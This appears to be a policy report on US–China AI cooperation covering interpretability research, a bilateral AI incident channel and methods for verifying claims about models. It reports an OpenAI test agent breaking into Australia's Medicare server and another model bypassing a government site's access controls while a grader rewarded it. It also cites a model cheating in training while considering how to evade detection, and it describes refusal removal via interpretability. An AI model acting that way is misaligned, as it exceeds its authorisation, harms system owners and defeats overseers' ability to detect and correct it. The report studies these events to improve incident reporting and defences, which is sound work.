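Here x is the recorded activity, f lists how strongly each feature is active, and x̂ is the activity the network rebuilds from those features. The function σ sets weak values to zero, and training sets W and b. The first part of the loss measures how far x̂ is from x. The second counts the active features, and λ sets the penalty for each one.

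Each layer of Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3-8B represents a token as 4,096 numbers. *Qwen-Scope* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits that representation into about 65,000 features and allows only 50 or 100 to be active at once, which serves the same purpose as the penalty.

### Tracing how features produce an answer

A list of active features does not explain how a model gets from a question to an answer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed a method at Anthropic that does this in six steps:

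1. Train a network called a cross-layer transcoder to reproduce the main calculations in the model's layers, using features of which few are active at once.
2. Put the transcoder in place of those calculations. In a small research model, the replacement chose the same next token as the original for half of a set of prompts that left out the easiest ones.
3. Pick one prompt and add back whatever the replacement gets wrong on it, so that the outputs match exactly.
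4. Calculate how much each active feature adds to each later one, by multiplying its activity by the strength of the connection between them.
5. Drop the features and connections that barely affect the answer. This typically removes nine in ten features and about a fifth of the behaviour explained.
6. Change features in the original model and check whether the answer changes as the remaining connections predict.

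When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, for example, one group of features represented the sum as roughly 92 and another represented its last digit as 5, which together gave 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if both numbers had ended in 9. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, though the same logic predicts 92.

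The method doesn't explain why attention, the part of a model that draws on earlier words, picks some words over others. People also have to label the features, and Ameisen and colleagues made many labeling mistakes even for addition, where they could check every case. They expected features for refusing requests to be much harder to label.

### Studying a model with 70 billion parameters

Suppose an American and a Chinese team each want to study the same open-weight model with 70 billion parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, the weights take up 140 GB of the 640 GB of memory on a server with eight H100s, leaving 500 GB for everything else.

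A typical model of this size has 80 layers, with 8,192 numbers in each layer's activity. The table assumes a billion tokens of text and chips running at 40% of full speed.

| Task | Storage or memory | Time on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model and record one layer | 16 TB of disk | 12 hours |
| Record all 80 layers | 1,300 TB of disk | 12 hours, if the disks keep up |
| Train a sparse autoencoder with 131,072 features on one layer | About 35 GB of memory | 1 hour |
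| Change a feature and test 1,000 prompts | Little beyond the model itself | Minutes |

A billion tokens is modest, and with nine billion the first task would take almost five days. Even so, a university with one good server could study a few layers thoroughly. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, already lists a sparse autoencoder for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

Tracing whole answers takes much more computing power. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a cross-layer transcoder would take about 210 hours on one H100 for a model with 2 billion parameters, and 3,844 hours for one with 9 billion. Their figures imply that the larger transcoder would have about 380 billion parameters, some 40 times as many as the model it explains. It would not fit in the memory of eight H100s. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the teams would need a large cluster or a simpler transcoder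 that handles one layer at a time.

### What large releases cost

The companies that publish collections of these tools report the computing and storage they used rather than the money they spent. Google DeepMind (2024) used about 15% of the computing it took to train the model Gemma 2 9B to make its first collection, Gemma Scope. Gemma 2 9B was trained on 8 trillion tokens, so the collection took roughly 6.5 × 10²² operations, or a month on 64 H100s. The recordings filled 20 pebibytes, about 22,500 TB.

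The successor, Gemma Scope 2, took about 110,000 TB of storage, and its tools have more than a trillion parameters in total, according to Google DeepMind (2025). It covers models with up to 27 billion parameters, but McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (*Gemma Scope 2*, 2025) trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. If Google limits its most resource-intensive tools to small models, a joint university project will have to as well.

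Alibaba did similar work with far less computing power. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders for three Qwen3 models on 14 Nvidia H20-3e chips. The H20 is a slower chip that Nvidia designed for China under earlier export rules, and 14 of them have about the same TPP as two H100s. The autoencoders cover every layer of the models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, but only the first nine layers of the 8-billion one. Chip controls may limit the size of such work in China, but they don't prevent it.

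### What American and Chinese groups have done

He and colleagues, from Alibaba and the Beijing Institute of Technology, followed the method that Google published with Gemma Scope. To test their tools, they looked for features that were active while a model refused to help with hacking, then strengthened those features. This made the model more likely to refuse other requests too, including harmless ones. They counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry", so some of the effect may be a change in wording.

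Deng and colleagues, also at Alibaba, studied seven Qwen models and used the features to correct faults, such as switching into the wrong language. Activity in a Chinese-language feature rose in the tokens before a model switched to Chinese, and training that suppressed such features made switching rarer. In Qwen3-8B, unwanted switches to Korean fell by about 80%, but those to Chinese fell by only about 30%. The team also tried the method on American models, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama.

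OpenMOSS, a group at Fudan University in Shanghai, filled a gap in Anthropic's tracing method by adding features for attention. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) reports that anyone can now use the extended method on Qwen3-1.7B through Neuronpedia. Because Fudan is on the Pentagon's list, an American university might hesitate to work with the group directly.

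Models and tools have also moved in the other direction. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for tracing how popular open-weight models reach their answers. Michael Hanna, who took part in Anthropic's fellowship programme, worked with colleagues to train transcoders for Qwen3. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) used these transcoders to look for signs that a model prepares for a word before writing it, and found that this becomes more common as models grow. Lin and colleagues also describe a draft attempt to repeat an Anthropic study of emotion concepts on six small models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families.

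Nearly all of this is reuse of published work, which didn't require anyone to agree on a plan or share anything unpublished. Neuronpedia's support for the OpenMOSS method comes closest to cooperation, because someone had to make the two groups' software work together. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe a joint project on circuit tracing in which five non-Chinese organisations (Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three smaller ones) repeated and extended one another's work. American and Chinese academics write safety papers together, and some of those papers are probably about interpretability, but Google and Alibaba each built their large collections of tools alone.

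In a joint project, one team could test the other's explanation of how a model works. An American team could trace how an open-weight model answers a set of questions and record how it expects the answers to change if particular features are altered. A Chinese team could then alter those features and run the questions in English and Mandarin, without seeing the predictions. Each team would need only the public weights and a server.

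### Whether findings carry over to closed models

The methods work well across different models. Sparse autoencoders work on American and Chinese open-weight models, and Anthropic has used both circuit tracing and its newer text-description method on closed Claude models. But each model needs its own tools. The text-description method starts from copies of the model being studied, so an outside team cannot prepare it for a closed model in advance.

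Specific findings sometimes hold across models too. Anthropic's researchers had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represented a possible rhyme before it began the second line of a couplet. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the same prompt to the newer and more capable Opus 4.6 and also found a planned "rabbit". When they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description of the model's activity and converted the description back into activity, the rhyme changed in about half of their attempts. Haiku also did addition in much the same way as Anthropic's small research model.

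These comparisons all involve models from one company, which may share training data and design. There is a little evidence across companies. The LessWrong post *explaining sae features with foreign natural language* converted 45 features from a Qwen model into the corresponding patterns in Google's Gemma 3, then used a tool trained on Gemma to describe them. These descriptions were much closer to those from Qwen's own tool than descriptions of random patterns were. So the two models seem to organise some concepts in similar ways, though both are open and 45 features is a tiny sample.

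*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, however, gives a reason to distrust small models as stand-ins for larger ones. If planning becomes common only in larger models, a team that studies a small one could wrongly conclude that models don't plan. It could make the same mistake about deception or about recognising a test. Results can also depend on which layer of a model researchers examine. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a model known to have a hidden motive, descriptions from a layer just before the middle revealed the motive, but those from a later layer did not.

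A joint team can therefore expect its methods to be useful for closed models, but it should treat its findings as guesses about those models. Testing a guess would require the model owner's help, for example through supervised remote access.

Companies have found things inside their own models that outsiders could not have found. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* reports that when Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, the tool's descriptions showed the model considering how to avoid detection. The descriptions can get details wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions sometimes mentioned things that were not in the text, so the researchers looked for recurring themes and checked them by other means.

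### Better models and weaker safeguards

Interpretability can make models more capable, and Alibaba's work is the clearest example. Deng and colleagues used features to make models repeat themselves endlessly during training, so that they would learn not to. In the largest model tested, this raised the score on school mathematics in several languages from 76.6% to 82.4%, while ordinary training of the same kind raised it to 77.6%. Scores on some other tests fell slightly.

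Even their safety training mainly made the model more useful. The researchers wrote 4,000 examples to activate safety features that ordinary training data had missed, and combined them with 4,000 ordinary safety examples. Training on this mixture produced an overall safety score of 77.75%, compared with 71.75% for training on 8,000 ordinary examples. The whole gain came from refusing fewer harmless requests, 20.5% instead of 34.5%. The model also complied with slightly more harmful requests, 24% instead of 22%. Customers would prefer the model trained on the mixture, but a government worried about misuse might not.

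Anthropic benefited similarly. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language, and researchers used the descriptions of the model's activity to trace the problem to faulty training data.

However, these examples are mostly repairs to particular faults. Deng and colleagues first tried to use features to produce better answers for the model to learn from, but gave up because this was not enough for problems that need several precise reasoning steps. The Alibaba teams also learned many of their methods from papers by Google and Anthropic. A joint project that published its results would give a rival little beyond what it could learn by reading them, so the risk to an American lead comes mainly from publication.

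Research on how models work inside can also help people remove safeguards. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues reported that refusal in 13 open-weight chat models depended largely on a single pattern in their activity, and that removing it stopped the models from refusing many harmful requests. McDougall and colleagues list both fixing jailbreaks and finding new ones among the possible uses of Gemma Scope 2. Deng and colleagues warn that interpretability research "does not yet provide sufficient safeguards against misuse". Their terms forbid harmful use of their tools, but will not stop someone who has already downloaded the tools.

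Defenders can use the same knowledge to find out why a safeguard fails and to build one that doesn't depend on a single pattern. Joint work on refusal in open-weight models would also add little to what an attacker can already do, because anyone who holds a model's weights can weaken its safeguards by retraining it, without understanding how it works. People who can only send questions to a closed model cannot change its internal activity. A simple recipe could still help people who have a model's weights but lack the skill to retrain it.

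The partners can reduce even that risk by choosing their topics carefully. Research on whether a model recognises tests, or on whether its written reasoning matches its internal activity, is less useful to an attacker than research on refusal. It is also more relevant to what both governments need to know before they can trust a test result.

### If leading laboratories publish less

AI companies had not generally cut back on publishing by mid-2026. Anthropic released code for its new method in May, and in June its *Circuits Updates* (2026) shared early results that it compared to a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. Google's priorities have changed more. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says the team has given less priority to fundamental research on tools such as sparse autoencoders, even as it released its largest collection of them.

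If the companies did stop, researchers in both countries would keep every model and tool they had already downloaded. OpenMOSS has shown that a university group can improve a leading company's method, and Alibaba has published collections of its own. But new methods would probably appear more slowly, because Google and Anthropic developed most of the methods that the Chinese groups have built on. Researchers would also lose nearly all evidence about closed models, which is their best way of judging whether work on open models is still relevant.

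Joint projects would then matter more, since neither side could learn as much from published papers. They would also be harder to arrange, because a company's engineers might need a licence to explain an unpublished method to a Chinese partner, who today can read about it in a published paper.

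## Telling the other side about AI incidents

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to open a channel for warning each other of AI incidents, but neither has said publicly what counts as an incident or who would answer. Export controls are not the main obstacle, because a first warning consists of facts such as when an AI system entered a computer and whether it has stopped, which a government can report without revealing how the developer built the model. Later reports on causes and repairs are harder to share because they may contain a company's unpublished methods or describe unfixed software flaws.

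### What the governments have announced

Each government described the channel in one sentence in September. The White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", and the Chinese text uses the same words with "AI" in place of "SI", as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*. Since Washington uses SI as another name for AI, the two sentences probably cover the same systems.

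American descriptions of the channel have changed. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Bessent proposed alerts for incidents that could threaten national security, but did not explain how they would work (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). A report the next day said that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted, and that the two sides had kept chip export controls out of the talks (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The agreed texts then dropped the reference to national security and mentioned only "incidents". On 10 November, Bessent described a direct channel through which either side could quickly report "serious incidents" involving its own models (EconoTimes). That wording fits a model that a company runs itself. It fits less well if criminals in a third country misuse a Chinese open-weight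 model, because this may happen without anyone in China knowing.

The public statements leave at least four matters open:

- what makes an incident serious enough to report
- which office on each side sends and receives warnings, and whether it is staffed at night
- what a notice has to contain
- what the other government should do next, such as confirm receipt or report what it finds

As of 5 December, neither government appears to have settled any of these in public, or announced that the channel is working.

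The two governments also see the channel's wider purpose differently. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, as writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". On 28 September, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said Beijing was willing to keep talking to Washington about AI but also stressed the central role of the United Nations, Xinhua reported. This difference need not prevent a channel between the two countries, but it could matter if China later wanted to include others, such as Australia and Germany, where American AI agents have already caused trouble.

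### Where to set the threshold

If the threshold for reporting an incident to the other side is too low, officials will stop paying attention to the reports. *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (Wang Zhiyuan, 2026), a commentary on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, recorded 306 cases of AI systems getting out of control in July 2026. That is about ten a day, most of them presumably minor.

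Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, give the most precise public definition of an AI incident in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a set of provisional recommendations published in July. Their definition covers events in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. It excludes slow problems, such as a gradual decline in a model's performance.

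The table applies this definition and Bessent's September wording to four kinds of event.

| Event | Could it threaten national security? | Does it endanger life or property and need an urgent, large-scale response? |
|---|---|---|
| A model enters a foreign government's statistics server and reads files | Probably, if it looks like spying | No |
| Agents take over a small foreign website | No | No |
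| A military AI system wrongly identifies a foreign ship as a threat | Yes | Possibly |
| Criminals steal the weights of a leading model | Yes | Probably |

The first event shows a gap in the IAPS definition. A model that reads files on a government server may hurt nobody, but the government that finds it there could easily mistake it for foreign espionage. The two countries could close the gap by also reporting any case in which one country's AI system enters or alters a government or critical infrastructure system in the other without permission. Officials could apply that rule without first agreeing on how dangerous the event was.

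The ship example is based on a reported near miss. Wang writes that, according to a CNN report on 18 September, an American military analyst had used a chatbot that spring to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear weapons parts bound for Iran, and aircraft took off for a boarding operation before a senior analyst noticed the mistake. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the matter. Wang suggests that the report led to the incident channel, because Bessent proposed the channel two days later. The timing is weak evidence, because Trump and Xi had already discussed AI talks in May. But the case does show the limits of a voluntary channel, because once the Americans had called off the operation, they had little reason to tell China how close they had come to boarding the ship.

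Wang also asks who would judge whether a threat was serious, and writes that China does not want one side to define this alone. Researchers could help without sharing secrets. Suppose an American and a Chinese team each read descriptions of the same 200 public incidents and mark those they would want to hear about. Each marks ten, but only six are the same. Although the teams agree on 96% of the incidents, each left out four of the ten that the other marked. Those eight disagreements would give officials specific cases to discuss. Elmgren and Koh suggest building on existing public schemes for classifying incidents, including one from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

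### Proposals for the channel

Elmgren and Koh propose a voluntary channel between the two countries for sharing technical facts only, not for assigning blame, exchanging intelligence or arguing about AI policy. Officials would use it regularly for routine exchanges so that it would work in an emergency. The plan has three levels of use, based partly on a distinction by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, between sharing information, reporting incidents and responding to them.

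The plan puts civilian agencies in charge, because military contacts tend to stop when relations worsen. The State Department could lead, with help from the Commerce Department's CAISI. State already runs the American end of a nuclear notification centre, and CAISI has agreements to test leading developers' models before release. China's foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main AI regulator. Alternatively, the regulator could lead, so that warnings reach technical staff sooner.

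The Treasury, which now leads the American side of the AI talks, has no role in this arrangement. China had not named an office for the channel by late September, according to Wang. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side of the earlier AI dialogue, and that four Chinese agencies, including the Cyberspace Administration and the industry ministry, played supporting roles. Both governments therefore have people outside the departments now running the talks who have relevant experience. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise follow-up, the leaders' support will produce "a channel rather than a process".

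IAPS has also proposed a standing forum. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* recommends regular meetings at which the two sides would agree on definitions, share routine information, write notification procedures and review past incidents. A coordinating group would oversee smaller groups that include technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and companies. The companies matter because they run most of the models and will usually know about an incident first. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the American proposal lacked a role for the private sector.

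The two IAPS plans could work together, with the forum writing the rules and the channel carrying the warnings, but they differ on the military's role. Elmgren and Koh exclude the military from the channel, while Godek and Elmgren would include it in the forum and adapt existing defence channels to cover military AI in the physical world. With the military involved, a case like the cargo ship would reach someone who could quickly recall the aircraft, but the arrangement would also depend on military contacts, which politics has interrupted most often.

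The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, also stresses regular contact. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking". The institute's CATALINK project aims to build a crisis communication system that is hard to disable. This is especially relevant to AI because an AI-assisted attack could shut down the networks officials rely on. AI can also imitate a voice or write a convincing fake message, so each side would need a way to confirm that a warning came from the other.

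### When hotlines worked and when nobody answered

The United States and the Soviet Union opened their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. It carried typed messages, partly because hurried translation of speech could cause mistakes, and operators tested it every hour. During the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, and President Lyndon Johnson sent aircraft to investigate. Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet leadership that the aircraft were there only to investigate, and Moscow passed the message to Egypt. A notice about an AI incident would likewise let one side explain an action before the other had to guess what it meant.

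In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other immediately about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon, which gave officials a clear threshold for reporting. Christopher LaRoche, who discusses Cold War contacts in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that Washington and Beijing have no such shared criteria for AI, EconoTimes reported.

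The US–China record is less encouraging. Elmgren and Koh report that Chinese officials did not answer calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline after American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001. Calls on a separate line between the defence ministries require 48 hours' notice, and China also did not use that line during disputes in 2022 and 2023.

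In the crises of 1999 and 2001, American officials were trying to explain themselves to an angry government that had lost people. Chinese officials may have been unwilling to speak before their leaders had decided on a position. The US government would be in much the same situation if it reported that an American model had broken into a Chinese server. The channel should therefore accept written notices that remain useful even if nobody answers the phone, and Beijing should have a simple way to confirm receipt without committing itself to believing them.

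Godek and Elmgren modelled their forum on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which the two defence ministers signed in 1998. Under it, naval and air force officers meet to discuss how to avoid accidents at sea and in the air. It did not prevent the Hainan collision three years later, in which a Chinese pilot died, or China's detention of the 24 American crew members for 11 days. China cancelled the meetings in August 2022 in protest at Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and they resumed in April 2024.

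Godek and Elmgren argue that such talks can last if they are regular and narrow and both sides see some value in them. The maritime talks have lasted more than 25 years, but they stopped during one of the periods when they were most needed. Nobody can say how many collisions they prevented. AI incidents would also be harder to manage, because naval officers command their own ships, while officials in an AI forum would depend on companies to tell them what had happened.

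A closer precedent is the 2013 agreement between the United States and Russia to use their nuclear notification centres for messages about cyber incidents. In October 2016 the Obama administration used this channel to warn Moscow against interfering in the US election. That message was an accusation, a use that Elmgren and Koh hope to keep out of an AI channel.

### What happened at Medicare

In June 2026 OpenAI was testing an agent without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, the agent turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which publishes figures on the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages to reconstruct what happened next.

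| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the agent got in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the system | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the site | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security team sees the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The team confirms the flaw | 88 |

OpenAI told Services Australia that the model had found a way to run commands on the server through its public reporting page, without a password. The model read parts of program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen patients' records or personal information, deleted data, or kept a way to get back in.

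OpenAI's public statement was less complete, mentioning aggregate statistics and file names but not the test file, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent had written files to the server, which Novaknown considered the least supported part of the story. OpenAI's email now supports his claim, at least for the one test file. Leaving such a detail out of a notice to a rival would be a serious mistake, because the rival may find the file and then doubt everything else in the notice.

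OpenAI's email went to an address where the public reports security problems, which staff checked once a day. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the incident nine days later. A line between governments could have saved most of those nine days, but it could not have shortened the first 54, when OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done. Another 29 days passed between OpenAI's internal record of the incident and its email.

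By mid-October OpenAI had published accounts of 19 incidents, most of which it had discovered or disclosed months after they occurred, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI has argued that the industry lacks a standard for disclosing such events (Fortune, 2026). Since January 2026 California has required leading developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, but its definition centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk, so the Medicare incident would probably not have counted. Elmgren and Koh accept that domestic reporting is underdeveloped in both countries, but they would open the channel anyway because AI risks are growing quickly and the channel will take time to establish. That is reasonable, but the US government can't warn China about incidents that American companies haven't reported to it.

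### A first notice to Beijing

Suppose the agent had entered a statistics server at China's National Health Commission instead, and OpenAI had told the US government as soon as it found out. A first notice might read:

> An AI agent that the American company OpenAI was testing entered a statistics server of your National Health Commission between 18:00 and 19:00 UTC on 18 June. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. Neither OpenAI nor the US government told it to enter the server. The agent read program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created one test file. We attach the server's address, the internet addresses from which the agent connected, and the test file's name and location. OpenAI has found no evidence that the agent read patient records, deleted data or kept access, but its review is continuing. The agent has stopped. We advise you to close the server's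 public reporting page until you have examined it. Please confirm receipt. An engineer is available at all hours, and we will send an update within 24 hours. We will also tell you before OpenAI publishes anything.

The notice leaves out the exact instructions that let the agent in, the details of the model and how OpenAI trained it, and the agent's written reasoning. China does not need any of these to protect the server that day. It can close the reporting page, and advising it to do so does not reveal how to exploit the flaw.

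The attached details are the best protection against China mistaking the event for an attack. Chinese engineers can compare the times, internet addresses and test file with their own records. If these match, Beijing will know that the Americans have described the agent's actions accurately. A spy agency would also be reluctant to reveal addresses it might want to use again.

A warning is also more credible if it arrives before China has noticed anything than if it arrives after Chinese investigators have found the test file. Since November 2025 Chinese rules have given most network operators no more than four hours to report a serious incident to the authorities, so suspicion could reach senior officials within a day. In this example China would still have gone almost eight weeks without a warning. The notice should admit and explain the delay, since Beijing might otherwise assume that Washington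 had waited to see whether anyone noticed.

Even a complete and accurate notice could not prove that the event was an accident. An intelligence agency could carry out a deliberate operation and blame an out-of-control AI agent, and the records on the Chinese server would look much the same as after a real accident. The hardest sentence to write is therefore the one assuring China that the US government was not behind the event. The official sending the notice would have to check with American intelligence agencies first, because if the assurance later proved false, China would have good reason to ignore the next warning. If checking would take days, the official should send the other facts immediately and add the assurance later.

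The last sentence of the notice reflects another lesson from Australia, where officials worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. An unexpected announcement that an American AI had entered a Chinese ministry's computers could push officials to make a public accusation before they had finished examining the server.

### Sharing causes and fixes later

Once the immediate danger has passed, it is useful to ask why the agent broke in and how other developers can prevent similar break-ins. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested that cooperation could start with sharing limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, according to EconoTimes. OpenAI's disclosures show what that information might include.

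In one case, an OpenAI model bypassed the access controls on an unnamed government's website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds, Forlini reports. Its written reasoning included repeated doubts about whether this was ethical. A second model, which graded the first model's work, did not consistently treat the behaviour as a problem and marked some of the first model's answers as correct. A developer that uses such grades in training may reward a model for breaking in. A Chinese developer that uses AI graders could check them for this fault without learning anything about OpenAI's models.

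OpenAI responded by blocking its models from the live internet during training and evaluation, monitoring more of their activity, and improving the grading. The first two measures are easy to describe and copy. Sharing the grading methods is more sensitive, because a grader that catches cheating also helps a developer train a more capable model. A detailed, unpublished account of those methods could count as controlled know-how under American export law. The simplest solution is for the company to publish what it is willing to share and for the government to send China the link.

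Publication does not work for an unpatched software flaw, because it would show attackers where to look. American export controls on know-how about hacking software do not apply to reporting flaws or responding to cyber incidents. The larger obstacle is what may happen to the information in China.

### China's rule on software flaws

The September 2021 rules that restrict sharing undisclosed flaws with foreigners also require suppliers of software and network equipment in China to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days of learning about them. The rules encourage others who find flaws to report them. They generally forbid publishing a flaw before the supplier has fixed it, which is also good practice elsewhere. But two days is usually too short to write a fix and get customers to install it, so the government learns about many flaws while they can still be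 exploited.

Foreign governments worry that Chinese intelligence agencies use this information. In a 2023 report for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced how the ministry passes reports to other bodies, including one whose partners have links to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule was probably one reason Chinese state hackers were using more flaws that were previously unknown. Both findings give American officials a reason to be careful, though neither proves that hackers used a particular flaw because a company had reported it.

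Chinese companies have a strong incentive to comply. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free program used in computer systems around the world, and told the foundation that maintains it. The industry ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry as well.

The United States also keeps some flaws secret. When its agencies find one, they decide in an internal review whether to tell the supplier or save it for intelligence work. The main difference from China is that the United States has no general rule requiring every software supplier to report new flaws to the government within two days. Chinese officials could still reasonably suspect that details they sent through the channel would end up with American hackers.

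In the imagined case, the right approach depends on where the flaw is. If it is only in a program the Chinese health commission wrote for itself, the Americans can explain it fully, because nobody else is at risk. If it is in a commercial product that American hospitals also use, a full explanation could reach the Chinese industry ministry before those hospitals are safe. This worry is realistic because Novaknown found an old link to the Medicare service that suggests the site used software from the American company SAS, though the flaw may have been in Medicare's own programs.

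The rule would also hamper warnings from China. If a Chinese company's AI agent broke into an American hospital through an unknown flaw, the company could not legally describe the flaw to the hospital, but it could tell the product's supplier, even an American one. The two governments could therefore agree that suppliers should hear about a flaw first, and that the channel should carry only news of the break-in and advice on protecting the system until a repair is ready.

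## Joint research on checking each other's claims

American and Chinese researchers could work together in public to develop most methods of checking claims about AI, using open-weight models and ordinary laboratory equipment. But nobody has yet built a system that would let either government rely on a claim about the other's private models. The main obstacle is hardware, because both sides would have to trust the chips used for checking, and export controls limit what they can show each other about chips.

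In the example of the 400 hacking tasks, the limit was 14 successes, and Beijing had only Washington's word that the American model was within it. Beijing could check by running the test itself, but it would need the model. A limit on computing power is similarly hard to check, because an inspector who can see everything that runs in a data centre can also copy the company's secrets.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. A country has to show that the AI work it declares was what it claimed, and that it did no other large-scale AI work in known or hidden data centres.

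### Commitments, inspections and attestation

A cryptographic commitment fixes a set of records before anyone inspects it. After the test, the American team calculates a hash of each record and sends the hashes to Beijing. The team can't secretly change a record later, because nobody knows how to write a different one with the same hash. Beijing can't read the records from the hashes, but it could guess a short record such as "task 17, failed", hash the guess and look for a match. To prevent this, the team should add a long random number to each record before hashing it.

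The two sides also have to trust the hash function. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) presents a warhead-tracking prototype that combines hash functions, including a Russian standard, so that each country needs to trust only one of them. The United States and China could combine an American and a Chinese standard in the same way. Even then, a commitment proves only that nobody has changed the records since it was made, so it can't detect records that were false from the start.

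To test whether the committed records are true, Beijing picks some at random, and the American team has to open them. An inspector can check a record by running the model again with the same settings and seed, a number that fixes the model's random choices. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes how to compare the new output with the recorded one, token by token. But the inspector needs a computer that neither side can tamper with, and must not be able to take the model away.

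Hardware attestation is meant to provide such a computer. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area that the machine's owner cannot read or alter. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues put a model and a safety test into such an area, and the processor signed a statement linking hashes of both to the score. This kept the weights hidden from the tester and the questions hidden from the model's owner. The signature proves that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test, unless the manufacturer kept a copy of the signing key or someone has broken into the chip. It can't show whether the test was any good.

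### How many records to inspect

If 5% of the records are false and the inspectors draw 60 at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − 0.05)⁶⁰ = 95.4%

The formula assumes a very large set of records. With 400 records, 20 of them false, and no record drawn twice, the chance is slightly higher, at 96.4%.

The team must also commit to the records before it knows which ones the inspectors will draw, and neither side must be able to steer the draw. To prevent steering, each side can commit to a secret number, and the two sides then reveal both numbers and combine them to pick the records. The inspectors must also recognise every false record they open. If they recognise only half, the 95.4% chance of detection falls to 78%.

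A government may be able to cheat by falsifying fewer than 5% of the records, because it only has to change enough successes to failures to bring the number of successes down to 14.

| Tasks the model really solved | False records needed | Chance that 60 draws find one |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1 | 15% |
| 18 | 4 | 48% |
| 24 | 10 | 81% |
| 34 | 20 | 96% |

Inspectors would probably catch a big lie and miss a small one. The governments could inspect more records, or set the limit low enough that one or two extra successes would not matter.

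The method fails if the team leaves records out. Suppose the team runs all 400 tasks five times, and the model stays under the limit only once. The team commits to the records of that run and never mentions the other four. Every record is true, so the inspectors would find nothing false even if they opened all 400. To detect this, they need separate evidence of everything the computers did.

### The 1988 Joint Verification Experiment

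The United States and the Soviet Union also needed independent measurements to limit nuclear tests. Their Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped underground explosions at 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, but was not ratified until 1990. The Reagan administration argued that distant seismometers could not measure Soviet tests accurately enough, and wanted to measure them on site with a method called CORRTEX. *Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, describes a cable in a hole about 50 feet (15 metres) from the one that holds the bomb. The explosion's shock wave crushes the cable, and how fast it does so indicates the explosion's power.

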